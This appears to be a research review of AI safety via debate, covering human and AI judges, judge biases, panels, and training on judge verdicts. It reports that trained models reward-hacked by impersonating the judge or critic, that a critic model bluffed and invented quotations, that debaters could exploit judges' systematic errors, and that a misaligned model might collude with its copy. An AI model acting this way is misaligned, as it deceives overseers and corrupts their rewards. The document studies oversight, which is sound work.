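| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

People who heard a consultant were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. After a debate, they were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. Changing answers at random would not produce that pattern, so the debates gave people some useful information.

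Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant. But these models had little room to improve, since the facts were probably in their training data, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and lost a smaller share of their right ones. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too broad. It fits Claude Sonnet 4 and three much smaller models, all of which lost accuracy. Gemma 3 4B fell the most, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

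The AI models initially gave few wrong answers, so their correction rates are imprecise. Their counts also include each pair of statements twice, once with each side's speeches first.

#### Why the starting level matters

Suppose a judge starts out right on a share x of the questions. After the debate, the judge has lost a share m of the right answers and corrected a share c of the wrong ones. Final accuracy is

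x(1 − m) + (1 − x)c,

and debate improves accuracy only if

x < c / (c + m).

For the people in the table, c is 0.35 and m is 0.105, so the limit is about 77 percent. A judge with the same two rates who already knew 85 percent of the answers would be less accurate after a debate. For Claude Sonnet 4 the limit is about 63 percent, well below its starting accuracy of 85.3 percent. Both rates probably vary with the subject, so these limits are rough.

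The formula also separates the gain, which shows whether debate adds anything, from final accuracy, which matters to someone who just wants correct verdicts. The gain was largest for people, but all five of the larger AI models finished more than 20 points above them in final accuracy. That advantage came mostly from what the models already knew, so it may not carry over to a question nobody has answered.

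Carro and colleagues required each debater to follow a general line of argument, which probably made the judges' task easier. In the dispute about American policy, the debater defending the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It argued in its first speech, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." In a first speech written at the same time, its opponent pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater would have been harder to catch if it had been free to accept that Concorde flew and dispute only what the government did.

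### When the judge already has an opinion

Few people have firm views on the existence of mirror molecules, one of the ten subjects in that experiment, but many do on COVID-19, which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o debated 121 factual claims about the disease, with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could question them between rounds. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

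| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

These results include a direct comparison, unlike the human results of Carro and colleagues. The overall difference of 10 points was significant, but the difference for sceptics was not (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped mainstream judges most, but their test of whether its advantage depended on the judge's beliefs gave p = 0.13, so the gap between 15.2 and 4.7 points could easily be due to chance.

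Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate. The gap comes from consultancy, where mainstream judges were easier to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 40 percent of their final answers were right, compared with 61 percent for sceptics. Debate protected mainstream judges by giving them someone to argue for the answer they already had.

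The experiment is a weaker test of false beliefs than its design suggests. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges (about 61 versus 64 percent). A person's general view of the disease is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will be right about a specific claim. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still think, wrongly, that homemade cloth masks block as many particles as surgical ones.

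Carro and colleagues wrote their statements so that people's general beliefs about a technology would matter. Before the debate, people with the true general belief were right 61.7 percent of the time, and people with the false one were right 20.0 percent of the time. After the debate, they were right 70.2 and 44.4 percent of the time. The people with the false belief improved by 24 points but were still wrong more often than right. With about 45 people in each group, neither change was significant by itself.

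Consultancy also raised people's average confidence in that experiment from 57 to 73 percent, although their accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

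#### AI models with assigned beliefs

As described earlier, debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief written into its instructions. It did the same to GPT-5.2, lowering its accuracy from 16.7 to 5.6 percent when that belief was false. But under the same conditions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent and GPT-4o's from 17.7 to 26.8 percent. Debate can therefore correct some AI judges, though all of them kept most of their wrong answers.

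It is hard to say whether this resembles human stubbornness. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may only have given more weight to the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o profiles of their human judges, including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With a profile, the model was right after 78.5 percent of debates, compared with 69.8 percent without one and 70.1 percent for the people themselves. But it agreed with the matching person on only 66 percent of verdicts, and two judges with these accuracy levels would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. An overseer who wants to know how people will judge a debate therefore still has to ask people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive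 when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* has a similar warning about questions of opinion, on which an AI judge's own prior beliefs carry more weight.

### Errors a debater can look for

An average accuracy figure doesn't distinguish random errors from predictable ones. A judge who misreads one claim in 20 at random gives a liar a 5 percent chance on any given claim, which the liar can't improve. A second judge always gets the same 5 percent of claims wrong, perhaps because they sound scientific. Both judges score 95 percent on a test with randomly chosen claims. But a liar who can predict the second judge's verdicts and has 50 false claims to choose from has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one the judge will accept (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

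Carro and colleagues describe two works that develop this concern. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that regular errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. Geoffrey Irving had included juries in a 2025 research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge should be tested against the worst claims a debater could reach. The experiments above measure something closer to the average case, because the researchers chose the false statement.

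#### Style without evidence

The best evidence that people make regular errors when judging debates comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI system accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The styles mostly changed how a case was presented, and the underlying facts always came from the same story. Each story had one plain debate and two rewritten versions for each style and side, making 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit.

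The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59 percent of the time. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the styles had an effect as a group, but it doesn't identify which styles caused it.

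Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side whose speeches had been rewritten and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. An unscreened rewrite in the same style might therefore have less effect on people. But a debater trying to win would select its speeches in much the same way, so the screened debates may be a fair model of an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

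The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the plain debate, so its rebuttal answered speeches the judge never saw. It couldn't point out that the new version was merely longer or more technical. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to style, but it doesn't test whether a capable opponent can protect them from it.

Such help might be useful. Only 30 percent of the people who judged a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used a biased style. Those who identified it chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Both comparisons are only correlations, and people who read more carefully may have done better for other reasons.

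#### The number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people with no opponent arguing the other side. In text conversations about British policy, a persuader tried to raise the other person's agreement with a stated position. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

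Speed and length appear to explain the difference. The AI systems answered almost immediately with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length in a further experiment, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

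The listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Choosing a different kind of listener would not have helped much, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that the researchers examined.

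These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent was there to challenge false claims. The policy questions also had no correct answers. Still, a judge in a debate reads the same kind of prose, and an opponent with limited space cannot answer 37 claims. The results are a good reason to give both sides the same word limit, and they strengthen the earlier case for limiting the number of arguments.

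When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This offers an overseer little reassurance, since a judge normally gives a verdict straight after reading the arguments.

### When a panel helps

A panel can correct regular errors only if its members make different ones. Suppose again that each judge always gets 5 percent of claims wrong, that a majority decides, and that a liar can predict each judge's verdict.

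| Panel | Claims that fool the majority | Chance that at least one works, with 50 to choose from | With 1,000 to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, or any number with the same errors | 5% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Three judges with unrelated errors | 0.7% | 30% | 99.9% |
| Seven judges with unrelated errors | 0.02% | 1% | 18% |

A panel of three independent judges has an error rate below 1 percent in an ordinary test, but it still loses to a liar who has enough falsehoods to choose from. A panel of seven is much safer. Adding copies of the same judge doesn't make the panel any safer, although it makes the verdict look better supported. In practice, most panels fall between the first row and the other two, because people share many biases and AI models share many errors.

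#### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 percent, the best human result in the study.

Voting accounts for only part of the result. Across the experiments that supplied these groups, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. Three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence added two correct groups out of 72. Voting takes little effort and seems to help slightly, but the data aren't enough to show that the weighted version is better.

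Adding discussion to voting didn't improve accuracy. In another condition, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Individual accuracy was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent. Having one person talk with two AI models didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

#### Panels of AI models

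Carro and colleagues used panels of three or seven AI judges. They wrote either a true or a false general belief into each judge's instructions, so that one belief always had a majority of one. Two panels judged every debate, one where most judges were given the true belief and one where most were given the false belief, so overall accuracy began near 50 percent.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted independently, the debate raised their accuracy from 50.5 to 53.8 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. When they had to discuss the case and agree, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, a statistically significant drop. Much of this loss may come from the scoring rule, which counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. That happened to 4.1 percent of panels, and some of them would have been wrong anyway, so the rule accounts for at most 4.1 of the 4.9 points lost.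 An overseer who sends such cases to someone else would avoid some of that loss.

Discussion without forced agreement improved accuracy only in panels whose members differed. In panels of seven drawn from five models with different demographic profiles, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. Carro and colleagues tested this difference directly and found it significant. But the mixed panels varied both the models and the profiles, so it is not yet clear which mattered. They also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were better than Claude Sonnet 4 at giving up false beliefs when they judged alone.

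Increasing a panel from three to seven members made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure, as the calculation above would predict for copies of one model. There is less evidence about mixed panels, because they never voted without discussion in the experiment.

#### Do wrong views win in discussion?

The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to follow the majority. In panels of three, a judge that disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent.

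The direction of these changes led Carro and colleagues to question the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of three, minority judges assigned a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while those assigned a false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7 percent of the time. Wrong views seemed to have the advantage, even though the judges defending the right answer were more confident.

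This is weak evidence against the idea. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and in the mixed panels it went the other way. The setup was also quite different from a debate, because the judges were copies of a model, each told to believe something and discuss it, and none had a reason to look for the flaw in another's argument. The results are a good reason not to let identical AI judges reach a verdict by discussion, but they are little evidence of whether a skilled debater can expose a liar.

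On present evidence, the safest way to run a panel of AI judges is to use different models, collect their votes before they see each other's answers, and leave disagreements visible. Human judges can vote the same way. Discussion may still be useful for finding an argument that one member missed, provided the first votes stay on record.

### Tests to run on a judge

The trial described earlier checks whether a judge benefits from a critic. A judge can pass it and still make systematic errors that a debater could exploit. Three further tests check for the most obvious of these errors, using questions whose answers the experimenters know.

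#### Swap the order

Running each debate in both orders, the safeguard recommended earlier, also tests an AI judge. Gemma 3 4B was right 67.7 percent of the time when the true case came first and 27.3 percent when it came second. The debates were the same in both orders, so at least 40 percent of its verdicts must have changed with the order. Its average accuracy of 47.5 percent is close to chance and doesn't show this strong preference for the first speaker. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap, 83.3 against 42.4 percent. Carro and colleagues found no significant order effect for Claude Sonnet 4.

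People remember what they have read, so experimenters should randomly assign each person to one order rather than show them both. Liu and colleagues found that people were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier. Using both orders for every story would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

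#### Equalise the length

The experimenters can write three versions of each debate from the same evidence: one with both cases the same length, one with the true case twice as long, and one with the false case twice as long. The extra words should repeat or elaborate existing points without adding new ones. Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time when the lengths are equal, 76 percent when the true case is longer, and 62 percent when the false case is longer. The longer case then wins 76 percent of the time when it is true and 38 percent when it is false. The average is 57 percent, 7 points above the 50 percent expected if length had no effect. That effect is nearly as large as the effect of the styles in the detective debates.

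A word limit for both sides removes most of this advantage, but a debater can still make more claims in the same number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. A second round of the test should therefore keep the lengths equal and vary the number of claims.

#### Split known-answer questions by prior belief

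The judge should answer each question before reading the arguments and again afterwards. The experimenters then count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

| | Right answers lost (of 80) | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge E | 0 | 2 | 82% |
| Judge F | 8 | 10 | 82% |

E almost never changes its answer, while F changes its answer fairly often and usually for the better. The two are equally accurate here only because they began with 80 percent of the answers right. If they began with 50 percent right, the same rates would make E 55 percent accurate and F 70 percent. F is the better choice for subjects where the judge's first answer is often wrong. E is better where that answer is right more than 80 percent of the time, though the debate then adds very little.

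The number of questions the judge initially gets wrong limits the precision of this test. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of 30 wrong answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 61 percent. With an AI judge, it is better to collect more questions that it gets wrong on its own than to write false beliefs into its instructions, because writing them in also tests how well it follows instructions. With human judges, experimenters can ask about the general belief first and recruit until both groups are large enough. They should also compare the groups directly, since a statistically significant gain in only one group may just mean that group was larger.

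## Using verdicts to train AI systems

In most experiments so far, the verdict had no effect on the debaters. If a developer uses verdicts to train them, the debaters change in whatever way wins more verdicts. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This happens whether an answer scored well because it was right or because the judge made a mistake.

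Training on a judge's verdicts can make a rare mistake common if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than other answers. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers falsely claim that an expert has confirmed the result. These answers are all wrong, but the judge accepts 90 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of the others. If each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the odds of the false claim grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. The claim appears in about 37 percent of answers after 10 rounds and 97 percent after 20. If the judge had been tested before training, only about 1 percent of the test answers would have contained the claim.

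*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge is an AI model. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward without doing the task better, and judge hacking is one form of it. When the team trained a model to convince a judge with no critic present, the model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the missing critic. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments.

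Tricks like this spread easily because they work on many questions. The team also trained models on a fifth of the original problems. A model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. A model rewarded by the judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on practised ones. The team thinks this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

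### Early work

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed the first clear gain from training debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read. They adjusted the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, to match human verdicts. Before the adjustment, it agreed with a consultant 72 percent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

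Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants brought no such gain. But Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so the training rewarded the model for defending wrong answers as well as right ones. Their result therefore does not show whether debate can teach a model to give better answers.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The DeepMind team investigated that question with debates about mathematics problems between a proposer, Alice, and a critic, Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right, and her reward is the share of votes in her favor. If she wins six votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model plays both roles and learns from both.

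Bob's reward rises only when Alice loses votes, even if she is right. The team first instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end. When the team instead told him to attack as strongly as possible, he learned the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

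The team knew every answer but didn't use the answers in the debate training, only to measure its results. For comparison, it also trained the model against the judge with no critic, and separately with the true answers as the reward.

To measure the quality of the judge, the team used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

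TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, however many it accepts. Judge B in the first section, who accepted 64 of 80 right answers and 5 of 20 wrong ones, scores

(64 × 15 − 5 × 16) / √(69 × 80 × 20 × 31) ≈ 0.48.

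The team counts a fall in this score during training as reward hacking.

#### Accuracy at the peak

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The last row serves as an estimate of the best the judge's rewards could achieve. Without a critic, the model fell 4.67 points short of it. Debate recovered 2.11 of those points, so the share recovered is

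(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share is imprecise because it is one small difference divided by another. If debate's real accuracy were 73.7 percent, the lower end of its 95 percent interval, the share would be 23 percent. The true-answer figure also comes from a single training run. The team calculates a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

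#### Accuracy after the peak

The results after the peak matter more than the two points. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its highest value, and the judge's MCC held steady for much longer.

On a task without an answer key, a developer sees only the reward. The reward can keep rising after accuracy has peaked, so the developer would probably train past the best point. Only someone who had the answers could have obtained the 72.63 percent in the table. A developer using debate could expect to end up near 74.74 percent without knowing when to stop.

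Alice trained more slowly in the debate run than in the baseline, which may account for part of the delay in hacking. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A baseline run at the same slow pace would help to separate the effect of debate from that of slower training. In debate's favour, Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and her accuracy did not decline after that.

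The transcripts also suggest the critic changed what the judge did. Without one, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge repeated Alice's steps and accepted claims she had not justified. With a critic, the judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step. Alice no longer impersonated anyone, but she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob pointed out steps she had really skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

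### Limiting what the critic can say

These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. When Bob wins almost every time, right and wrong answers earn nearly the same reward, so Alice has little to learn from. Accuracy collapsed in these early runs, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

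The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. All three kept training stable and led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice stayed accurate. The team concludes that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's finished solution and can look for the criticism most likely to defeat it. A word limit reduces that advantage but also restricts honest criticism. In the earlier tree problem, the critic needed only one sentence to identify the smallest possible total. But an error that depends on several earlier steps may take more than 150 words to explain, and without that explanation, the judge may accept the wrong answer.

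#### A critic who bluffs

The team doesn't require Bob to be honest. After training, a developer would use only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to challenge it as hard as he can, as a lawyer argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. But the team admits Bob fell short of this ideal. He used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

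The team's main argument for accurate rewards is that a model rewarded for getting round the rules in training may learn to do so more generally. Alice and Bob are the same model, so rewarding Bob's bluffs could also have this effect on the system that developers later use. The experiment measured answers to mathematics problems and did not test for this.

Bluffing was worst when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply helped considerably. The weakened judge then produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did without a reply, even though Alice used hers to answer in capital letters. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. These results partly answer a question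 that Elasky and colleagues left open, by showing that later rounds can be useful in training when the judge is weak.

#### Knowing an answer is wrong and proving it

Bob's difficulty seems to be convincing the judge. In a separate test, the team kept Alice fixed and used true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned fairly well to say whether her solutions were right, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The team suggests that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for Bob to learn from.

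The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This also happened without a critic, so the reward was responsible. The test was mild, because a model following an instruction to mislead has no aim of its own. The team acknowledges that an already misaligned model might collude with its copy in Bob's role to fool the judge.

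### Experiments with different results

Two other teams reached less favourable conclusions about the critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses both.

#### Better answers but worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier competition problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as proposer and critic. Their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a critic raised the proposer's accuracy. With this judge, as they had hoped, accuracy was between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers.

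But in the version where each side spoke twice, the judge's share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first speech and then call it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each version.

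Answers can improve during training even while verdicts get worse. Suppose 80 percent of answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 70 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 10 percent of the right ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts drops from 72 to 28 percent. Right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. But the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 8, so random variation in the verdicts can hide it much more easily.

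#### Little gain from a stronger critic

The research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then read each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was right.

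Drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rates highest has an effect similar to training, because it favours whatever the judge likes. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom of the 50, the chance of choosing it is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Every solution has a 2 percent chance of being chosen when n is 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18 percent chance when n is 10. The researchers strengthened the critic in the same way, by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

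The study used 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this drop, but strengthening that critic made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. The researchers don't consider it settled whether a stronger critic helps, because their method could not detect a small gain.

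#### What could explain the differences

| | Tasks | How the debaters improved | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Hard mathematics | Training, with critiques of up to 150 words | Higher accuracy, and the judge stayed reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics | Training, with longer speeches | Higher accuracy with the weaker judge, but the judge rejected many right answers |
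| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, proofs and puzzles | Selection from existing answers | Higher accuracy overall, with no clear gain from a stronger critic |

Length is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two training experiments. Wells and colleagues allowed speeches of up to 768 tokens, or well over 500 words. The critic also came to dominate in the DeepMind team's early runs without a length limit. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because accuracy collapsed in those DeepMind runs and kept rising for Wells and colleagues.

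The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. According to the DeepMind team, the model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems. A critic that wins only when the solution is wrong can get an average reward of at most 0.1 if 90 percent of solutions are right, and at most 0.3 if 70 percent are. On easy problems, a critic can therefore get much more reward by misleading the judge than by finding errors.

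When Wells and colleagues used the stronger 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, it also came to reject more right answers, though more gradually. They attributed this to the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. The DeepMind critic had both advantages in the main experiment, so the word limit and the stronger judge may have reduced their effect.

The results from Arcadia Alignment may differ because selection optimizes less strongly than training. Selection only picks from outputs the original model already produces, separately for each question. Training can take a trick the model seldom used and make the model use it everywhere, as happened when the DeepMind model learned to impersonate its judge. A fixed critic may work against slightly improved solutions but fail against a model that has had a long time to adapt to it. In preliminary DeepMind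 runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

Training the critic can also help when something other than the judge checks the critic's claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one specific way an answer is likely to fail, such as a test case for a program, and is rewarded only if an external validator confirms the failure. Answers contained an average of 21.6 correct facts with a trained critic and 17.8 with a fixed one. Factual precision was slightly higher with the fixed critic, which *RLAC* attributes to those answers containing fewer facts.

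This method needs a validator, which a judge of uncheckable arguments does not have. But a quotation checker like the one described earlier would have caught the quotations Bob invented.

### What makes a judge easy to hack

According to the DeepMind team, hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether this gap determines the speed and extent of hacking, or whether the quality of the judge matters more. The gap is usually larger when the model is strong, so an ordinary experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's quality.

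Wang combined two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of between 0.6 and 8 billion, making 12 pairings in all. The models solved school arithmetic problems, with no critic. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang measured how badly training fooled each judge by

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and F the share it accepted late in training. A value of 1 means that the judge ended up accepting every wrong answer. One 7-billion-parameter judge went from 16 to 47 percent, so h was about 0.37.

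Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also held up better. The correlation between this ability and h was −0.69 (95 percent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between h and the judge's lead over the model was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Two comparisons chosen in advance also count against the gap explanation. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a stronger model. Training with the smaller judge still reached Wang's main threshold for hacking 3.5 times sooner. But with only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it could solve almost as many problems as that model, so the experiment hardly tests the case the DeepMind team had in mind.

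Size alone predicted a judge's resistance poorly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge did worst. During training, it went from accepting 62 percent of the small model's answers to accepting 100 percent, while their accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent.

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted this answer. A critic could have caught the error by redoing the addition, but Wang did not test whether adding a critic would help.

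Wang is the paper's only author. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the manuscript under his direction. He proposed the questions, designed each stage, and says he checked every number and takes full responsibility. He committed to a written plan before each stage and reported where he departed from it. Because so few people were involved and the models were so small, the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them to choose a judge.

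Ideally, an overseer would know before training how a judge will fail. Wang tried to predict this from the judge's initial behaviour, but on three new judges the measure he selected was no better a predictor than their initial ability to tell right from wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts from weaknesses that other researchers have published and shows which of them a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge. Developers could use such results to screen judges, but only for known weaknesses.

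### Tasks without an answer key

The success on mathematics is weaker evidence about other tasks than it may seem, partly because the DeepMind team had the correct answers while designing the rules. The team could see that accuracy collapsed when Bob wrote without a limit and held up when he had one. A developer working on open-ended research or legal advice would have to choose a limit without seeing its effect on accuracy.

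Judging is easier in mathematics, where the judge can test many objections with a short calculation. Even there, vague complaints about incomplete proofs fooled the judge used by Wells and colleagues. The DeepMind team expects persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on subjective tasks.

Mathematics may be the harder case in one respect. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. If Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was right. When the reasoning is the product, as in a safety analysis, a serious flaw could be enough to reject the work.

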